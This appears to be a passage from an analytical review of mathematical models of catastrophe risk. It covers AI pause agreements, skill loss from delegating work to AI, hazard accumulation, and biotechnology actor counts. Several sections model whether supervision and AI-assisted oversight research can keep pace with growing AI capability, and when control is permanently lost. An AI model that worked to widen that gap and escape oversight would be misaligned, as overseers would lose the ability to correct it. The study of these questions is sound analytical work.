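The lagging country's catch-up time starts at 12 months. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, it drops below 6.89 months and the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last 31.8 months. The gain of 12.9 months is close to the 12 months that research capacity takes to double in the model, so the rule about doubling the slack holds approximately here too. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the required response time would be 13.8 months, longer than the initial 12.

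If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, since cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. A limit on new chips would delay collapse by slowing capability growth.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that a country loses its strategic position when a rival passes its frozen level of capability. In his example, a leader that a rival overtakes during a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, cheating by the country behind would not be decisive, and this limit would not apply.

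### When the limit is a level of AI capability

In some models, collapse begins once AI capability or use reaches a certain level, regardless of how it got there. If growth does reach that level, the shape of the growth curve affects only when collapse begins.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people lose skills that they delegate to AI. Skills grow with practice and fade without it, and people delegate more when AI is better than they are. K is the AI's capability relative to a human expert. In simulations, human skill settles above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 if K is below 0.80. It settles at 0.59 when K is 0.85, and at 0.16 when K is 0.90.

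Park and colleagues estimate K from four professional benchmarks by dividing AI scores by expert scores, with a maximum of 1. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 0.86 and GPT-4.1 0.96. On this measure, AI reached the threshold in March 2023, so assumptions about future growth don't affect the date. K can't keep growing exponentially because it can't exceed 1.

Crossing the threshold starts a decline that may take years. Park and colleagues estimate from pilots' results on situational awareness tests that a fully delegated skill fades by 0.2 percent a month, or only about 7 percent in three years. Students using GPT-4 declined faster, scoring 17 percent lower on unaided exams after four sessions. Because the decline can be slow, the absence of a general collapse so far is weak evidence against the threshold. The evidence for the threshold is also weak, because the data support the rates of forgetting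 but not the sudden drop, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from their model. The threshold also depends on how people work. At K = 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI nearly doubles the skill that remains, from 0.16 to 0.31.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, puts the threshold in the intensity of AI use, a, rather than in its capability. Using AI reduces the exploring and experimenting that keep people able to adapt. Exploration falls from s0 to s0 − αa, and a high level of adaptive capacity becomes unsustainable once exploration drops below a critical level s_c, which happens at

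a = (s0 − s_c)/α

With his illustrative values of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more capable AI would not move people closer to the threshold unless they used it more often. If AI encourages exploration, for example by suggesting competing hypotheses for the user to test, α is negative and more use increases adaptive capacity.

Battu also shows that giving up AI may not undo the damage, because people need some remaining adaptive capacity to rebuild the rest. But with his parameter values, they need little. Without AI, adaptive capacity returns to its normal level of about 0.95 from anything above 0.05, so only a long period of heavy use would cause permanent loss.

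### Crossing a limit on the way to safety

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) models the demand on supervisors as having a ceiling. Whether supervisors can cope in the long run depends on that ceiling and on their eventual capacity, but not on how fast AI capability grows. However, demand that eventually levels off below capacity can still exceed it for a time, and falling too far behind just once can cause a permanent loss of control.

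Suppose a load starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 12, while capacity starts at 8 and rises by 0.5 a year. After eight years, capacity exceeds anything the load can reach. If the load initially grows at a rate of 1.386 a year, it overtakes capacity after 2.4 years and stays above it until about year eight. If it initially grows at half that rate, it never overtakes capacity. If the failure is reversible, faster growth means several difficult years. If it is irreversible, the system survives only with slower growth, even though the ceiling is the same in both cases.

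### When oversight grows with capability

Most of these models treat protective capacity as separate from AI, but AI can also do research on how to monitor and control AI. Li and colleagues model this as a race. AI does all the research, and a fixed share θ of it goes into oversight. With C for capability and P for protective capacity, their equations are

dC/dt = c·C^(1−d)·[(1 − θ)·C]^λ

dP/dt = p·P^(1−d′)·(θ·C)^λ′

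As before, λ stands for the returns to research labour and d for how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ′ and d′ are the same quantities for oversight research, and c and p are constants.

Their theorem covers the case where λ is greater than d, which would make capability infinite at a finite date. As that date approaches, P/C falls to zero if λ′ − d′ is less than λ − d, and grows without limit if λ′ − d′ is greater. The share of research devoted to oversight changes the dates but not which of these happens. It affects the final ratio only when the two differences are equal. In that case, with λ at 1.40, d at 1.01 and otherwise identical equations, doubling the share from 10 to 20 percent triples the final ratio, from 0.05 to 0.15.

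Exponential growth in capability gives a different condition. If C grows at rate β and the share stays fixed, the second equation implies that protective capacity eventually grows at the rate

h = β·λ′/d′

Substituting this into the crossing formula gives

t* = ln(s)/[β·(1 − λ′/d′)]

for a system that is already growing at these rates. With a slack of 16 and β at 1.386, the crossing comes after 4 years if λ′/d′ is 0.5 and after 10 years if it is 0.8. If λ′/d′ is 1 or more, it never comes.

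Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows exponentially and λ′/d′ is 0.5. Oversight then grows at half the rate of capability and falls further and further behind, even though the share of AI research devoted to it rises towards 100 percent. Oversight can therefore fail to keep up even if capability never becomes infinite.

Whether oversight outpaces capability can depend on whether capability grows exponentially or hyperbolically. Suppose λ′ is 1.4 and d′ is 1.2. If capability grows exponentially, oversight eventually grows at a rate 17 percent higher than capability does and overtakes it. If capability grows hyperbolically, with λ at 1.40 and d at 1.01, oversight falls behind because λ′ − d′ is only 0.20 while λ − d is 0.39, and capability's acceleration leaves too little time for oversight research.

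The theorem describes the ratio in the long run, or just before an infinity that no real system reaches. Over a few years, giving oversight a larger share can still postpone a crossing and leave more time to intervene. Li and colleagues caution that using P/C to judge whether oversight is adequate is an assumption. They recommend measuring the returns to oversight research and how quickly its problems get harder, as well as how much money it receives.

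## Collapse as accumulated risk

When collapse is a random event, a model gives no date for it, only a probability that builds up over time.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

Let λ(t) now be the hazard rate, and Q(t) the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. In a short interval dt, Q shrinks by the fraction λ(t)·dt, so

dQ/dt = −λ(t)·Q

Dividing by Q and integrating from Q(0) = 1 gives Q(t) = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard curve up to time t. The probability of catastrophe by time t is 1 − e^(−H).

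With a constant hazard λ0, the area is λ0·t. If the hazard grows exponentially, as λ0·e^(βt), the area is (λ0/β)(e^(βt) − 1), and the probability of catastrophe by time t is

1 − exp(−(λ0/β)(e^(βt) − 1))

For a logistic hazard with ceiling L and growth coefficient k, the area is (L/k)·ln(1 + (λ0/L)(e^(kt) − 1)).

Each hazard in the table starts at 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this value for today's risk of a permanent, civilisation-ending catastrophe, matching an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The growing hazards all start at a growth rate of 0.347 a year, which would double them every two years if it lasted.

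| Hazard | Probability by year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Linear | 0.9% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 27% |
| Logistic, ceiling 1% a year | 1.2% | 4.4% | 13% | 29% |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 1.3% | 8.6% | 95% | over 99.9% |

For the exponential hazard at year 20, λ0/β is 0.00289 and e^(βt) is 2^10, or 1,024. The cumulative hazard is therefore 2.95, and half of it comes from the last two years. For the logistic hazard, the cumulative hazard at year 20 is only 0.14.

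A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence about which row is right, because that outcome is at least 91 percent likely under all four hazards. By the time survival became good evidence against the exponential, most of the danger would have passed or the catastrophe would have happened.

When the hazard grows exponentially, errors in its starting value, λ0, matter much less than errors in its growth rate. Halving λ0 delays the date at which the probability of collapse reaches 50 percent by about one doubling time, as with crossing times. The probability rises from 5 to 95 percent in about six doubling times, almost regardless of λ0.

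Capability can grow exponentially without the hazard growing exponentially. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and economic growth, considers a hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption. When consumption grows exponentially, that hazard rises by a fixed amount each year, as in the linear row. The paper also considers a hazard that rises with consumption but levels off at a maximum.

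These are assumptions, not estimates, and choosing between them can change the 20-year probability by a factor of ten. A forecaster who measures how far capability has outgrown control still has to choose, since neither the size of that gap nor its growth rate is a probability of catastrophe, as Sienicki and Sienicki caution.

### Counting the people who could end a civilisation

One way to estimate a hazard is to count the actors who could cause the catastrophe and multiply by the chance that each of them does. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos calls the number of such actors E and the yearly chance per actor P. His main model holds both constant, and growth in E appears only in an extension. If the actors are independent and the first use of the technology ends the civilisation, the median survival time is

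ln 2/(E·P), or about 0.7/(E·P)

If each of a million actors has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing collapse, the combined hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the median survival time is 693 years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could push it much higher. Between 2008 and 2015, more than 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques, and about 180,000 of them published five or more. Sotos uses these counts to show how many people might be able to exploit a future technique, and notes that far fewer were engineering organisms at the time. He has no data for estimating P, which covers every reason an actor might trigger the catastrophe, from hatred to incompetence.

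In their unfinished draft *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object that constant numbers are unrealistic for a society whose technology keeps improving. As equipment gets cheaper, more people can buy it. They assume that wealth follows a power law with an exponent of 1.59, so halving the price triples the number of people who can afford the equipment. If the price halves every two years, the number of potential actors doubles about every 15 months. They also let the technology itself become more dangerous.

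The next table applies their two kinds of growth to Sotos's example of a million actors, with ordinary exponential growth in both quantities.

| Number of actors | Danger per actor | 5% probability reached | 50% probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 51 years | 693 years |
| grows 2% a year | constant | 35 years | 135 years |
| doubles every two years | constant | 8.5 years | 16 years |
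| doubles every two years | doubles every two years | 5.2 years | 8.9 years |

Almost all of the difference comes from letting the hazard grow at all. It doesn't matter whether the number of actors grows or each actor becomes more dangerous, because the hazard is the product of the two and its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Growth also makes median survival much less sensitive to P, the hardest number to estimate. If P were ten times smaller, median survival would rise from 693 to 6,930 years with a constant number of actors, but only from 16 to 22 years if the number doubled every two years.

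The model's weak point is its assumption that the doubling continues. The million actors would become more than 240 million after 16 years and a billion, or about one person in eight, after 20. That many people could gain access to the technology only if no one restricted it. If the number levelled off at ten million, the hazard would be the logistic one in the first table. The probability of catastrophe within 20 years would then be 13 percent instead of 95, and the median survival time would be about 75 years. The limit on doubling is also why Sotos, who mainly studies survival over thousands of years or more, keeps the number of actors constant in his main model.

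Shovelain and Turchin conclude that the risk will rise from negligible to overwhelming within a single "dangerous decade", which could begin in the 2020s. In their example, the probability rises from 1.4 percent in year 10 to 98.7 percent in year 20. That calculation mistakenly multiplies the current number of actors by all the time that has passed, as if everyone who has the technology in year 20 had had it since year 0. Adding up the risk year by year gives 36 percent in year 20, and the probability reaches 98.7 percent about four and a half years later.

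Their example also uses e^(0.5t), which grows 2.7-fold every two years, although they describe it as a doubling. With a true doubling, the probability passes 1.4 percent in year 18 and 98.7 percent in year 34. The rise is still steep, but it begins later and takes about 16 years instead of ten.

Their formula for the danger per actor is more extreme. It is b·exp(c·e^(dt)), where b, c and d are constants, and they justify this doubly exponential growth by arguing that a growing number of researchers keeps shortening the distance to a dangerous technology. In their example, the probability rises from 2 percent to near certainty in about ten months. A few weeks later, each actor's probability exceeds 100 percent, which is impossible. The sudden jump therefore comes from an assumption that breaks down just when it has its largest effect, and they ask in the draft whether the formula needs a maximum.

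Shovelain and Turchin also describe how a smaller catastrophe could halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. They cite an estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. If that ratio stayed constant, a smaller catastrophe would come first in 67 to 75 percent of cases. But if the number of actors grew very fast, several smaller catastrophes could happen at once and together amount to a global one.

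### Risk per month and risk per step

These models treat risk as something that accumulates with time, but some risks come from developing something new. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent exposed to it. A step risk is concentrated around one event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

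Gan puts both into one hazard in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. With F for capability on his index from 0 to 1, and different letters for the two risks, the hazard is

λ = [m(F) + j(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here m(F) is the state risk per month while AI of capability F is in use, and j(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that an increase of ln 2 halves the hazard.

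If we ignore S for now, the step risk added up over time is the integral of j(F)·(dF/dt)·dt, which equals the integral of j(F)·dF. The total therefore depends on how far capability advances, and speed changes only when the risk arrives. If each doubling of capability carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, ten doublings carry a total chance of 9.6 percent, whether they take 5 years or 50.

State risk adds up to the integral of m(F)/(dF/dt)·dF, so moving faster through each level reduces it. The exponential formula from the start of the section shows this too. Since e^(βt) is C(t)/C0, the cumulative hazard when risk is proportional to capability is

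(λ0/β)·(C(t)/C0 − 1)

A society with a higher β accumulates less risk by the time it reaches a given level of capability, because it gets there sooner. With a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a society that doubles its capability every two years has a 95 percent chance of collapse by the time its capability has grown 1,024-fold. If it doubles every year, it takes half as long and the chance is 77 percent. But over a fixed period, the faster society accumulates more risk. After ten years, its chance of having collapsed is 77 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the slower one. People who disagree about whether speed is dangerous may therefore disagree only about whether to compare societies at the same date or at the same level of capability.

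Capability level is the better basis for measuring risk if development will reach the same endpoint regardless of speed, and if risk then falls or disappears. Gan's baseline makes this assumption, since it counts no risk after capability reaches the top of the index. If capability keeps growing, or if people might decide to stop at a lower level, going faster can change the total risk as well as its timing.

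Step risk also depends on how a step is measured. If every doubling of capability is equally dangerous and doublings take two years, the hazard stays constant over time. But if every added unit of capability is equally dangerous, each doubling adds twice as much risk as the one before, and the hazard grows exponentially. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Each draw is a step, but the comparison doesn't specify how many draws make up a doubling of capability or whether later draws are more dangerous.

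The speed of development can change the total risk of a given advance if simultaneous experiments interact. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard as proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, so doubling the speed throughout multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference. ζ might be higher if supervisors can't watch everything at once. Doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41 percent at ζ = 1.5 and lowers it by 29 percent at ζ = 0.5.

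Safety knowledge gives the strongest reason to slow down. Gan's model multiplies all of the hazard by e^(−S), where S is safety knowledge, so reaching a dangerous level later, with more knowledge, reduces both state and step risk. At full speed, his baseline has a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39, split equally between state and step risk, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* combines this hazard with an equation for AI-assisted growth, and three-quarters of the resulting risk falls in the last three months of the 18-month period.

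A 12-month pause at the start stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. A year of safety research cuts the later hazard by 64 percent, from 1.39 to about 0.5. Adding the small risk during the pause gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe overall. Gan took the chances of catastrophe with and without a pause from the AI Futures Project, where they are judgments, and fitted the productivity of safety research to reproduce them, so the 40 percent is not evidence that a pause would work.

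Even with such learning, delay can increase the accumulated risk. Gan gives an example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* with no step risk and a state risk that is the same at every level of capability. Safety knowledge in this example accumulates at the same pace however fast capability advances, so slower development adds months of exposure without making any month safer. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

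### Defences that grow with capability

The main objection to the claim that the hazard keeps rising is that the same growth may improve defences. Better biology makes it easier to engineer a virus, but also to detect an outbreak and design a vaccine. Wealthier societies can also spend more on safety.

Suppose capability raises the hazard in proportion and protective capacity lowers it in proportion. If capability grows at rate β and protective capacity at rate h, the hazard is λ0·e^((β − h)t). When h is greater than β, the hazard declines exponentially, and the total over all future time is finite:

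λ0/(h − β)

The probability that a catastrophe ever happens is then 1 − exp(−λ0/(h − β)). The table uses a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year and capability that doubles every two years.

| Protective capacity | Probability within 20 years | Probability ever |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 95% | 100% |
| doubles every 4 years | 16% | 100% |
| doubles every 2 years | 2.0% | 100% |
| doubles every 18 months | 0.8% | 0.9% |

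Defences that keep pace with danger can stop a load from ever reaching a limit, but when risk accumulates they only hold the hazard constant, and a constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain. To avoid that certainty, defences have to grow strictly faster than danger. If capability grows at rate β and protective capacity at rate h, and the hazard rises as capability to the power a and falls as protective capacity to the power b, this requires bh > aβ.

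Even when catastrophe is certain over infinite time, that certainty can be irrelevant in practice. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls as 1/(1 + t) also has an infinite total, but the total grows so slowly that the chance of catastrophe would take about e^693 years to reach 50 percent. How much the condition matters also depends on the planning period. Over ten years, the third and fourth rows of the table imply similar risks, about 1.0 and 0.6 percent, but over a century the risks are 9.5 and 0.9 percent.

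Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the condition can fail if technology raises the hazard faster while defences improve at the same rate as before. They suppose that technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k, while separate policies and tools multiply it by 1/(1 + t)². Total risk is finite if k is below 1. If an acceleration pushes k above 1, an eventual catastrophe becomes certain.

In their main model, society can always give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while survival becomes more valuable. If this effect is strong enough, the best policy lets the hazard rise at first and later pushes it down towards zero, so long-term survival is possible. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

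In the simulation, technology grows 2 percent a year and the hazard is 0.1 percent today. The hazard peaks at about 0.16 percent in around 25 years, then eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. The probability of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Because the decline is slow, more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

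Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* argues that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, since some risky technology already exists and stagnation would leave people exposed to it. The paper assumes that the technologies which create danger and those which reduce it speed up together, that governments choose the best policy for the value they place on the future, and that safety spending can always reduce the hazard without reducing consumption below its former level. The result supports faster technological growth in general, but gives much less support to faster AI development in particular. In an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk increases strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

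Sotos gives practical reasons why biological defences might not keep up with attacks. Each kind of attack may need its own defence. If a million attacks are possible and each defence takes a year to develop, a civilisation could remain exposed for a million years. Even once a defence has been developed, unless people have been vaccinated in advance, health authorities have to detect the attack, identify the agent, and make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold.

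Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closing when protection becomes affordable. The average number open at once is roughly the number discovered each year times the years each stays open. If the number discovered each year doubles every two years and each defence takes five years, the number of open vulnerabilities also doubles every two years. To keep that number constant, the time needed to develop and deploy each defence would have to halve every two years.

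Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how much protection a laboratory would need to meet a development deadline while keeping risk below a ceiling. In its scenario, the ceiling is roughly 1 percent a month, and without any safety research the most capable model would have a hazard about 57 times as high. Safety knowledge would therefore have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes about three months if the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety, so the halvings would take 17 of the 30 months that the scenario allows for everything, including development. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could both meet the deadline and keep the hazard below the ceiling.

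The effort needed to keep up also depends on the kind of defence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both use AI. The effort needed for detection rises with the attacker's level of capability, because methods that caught last year's attacks miss this year's. A preventive barrier that weakens attacks has to be rebuilt only as fast as the attacker's capability grows. Removing a dangerous capability, for example by never giving an AI agent permission to make payments, protects against any attacker, however capable.

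If the attacker's capability doubles every year, a cost proportional to its level is 1,024 times as high after ten years, while a cost proportional to its percentage growth rate stays the same. The second cost would fall over time if growth were linear and rise if it were hyperbolic.
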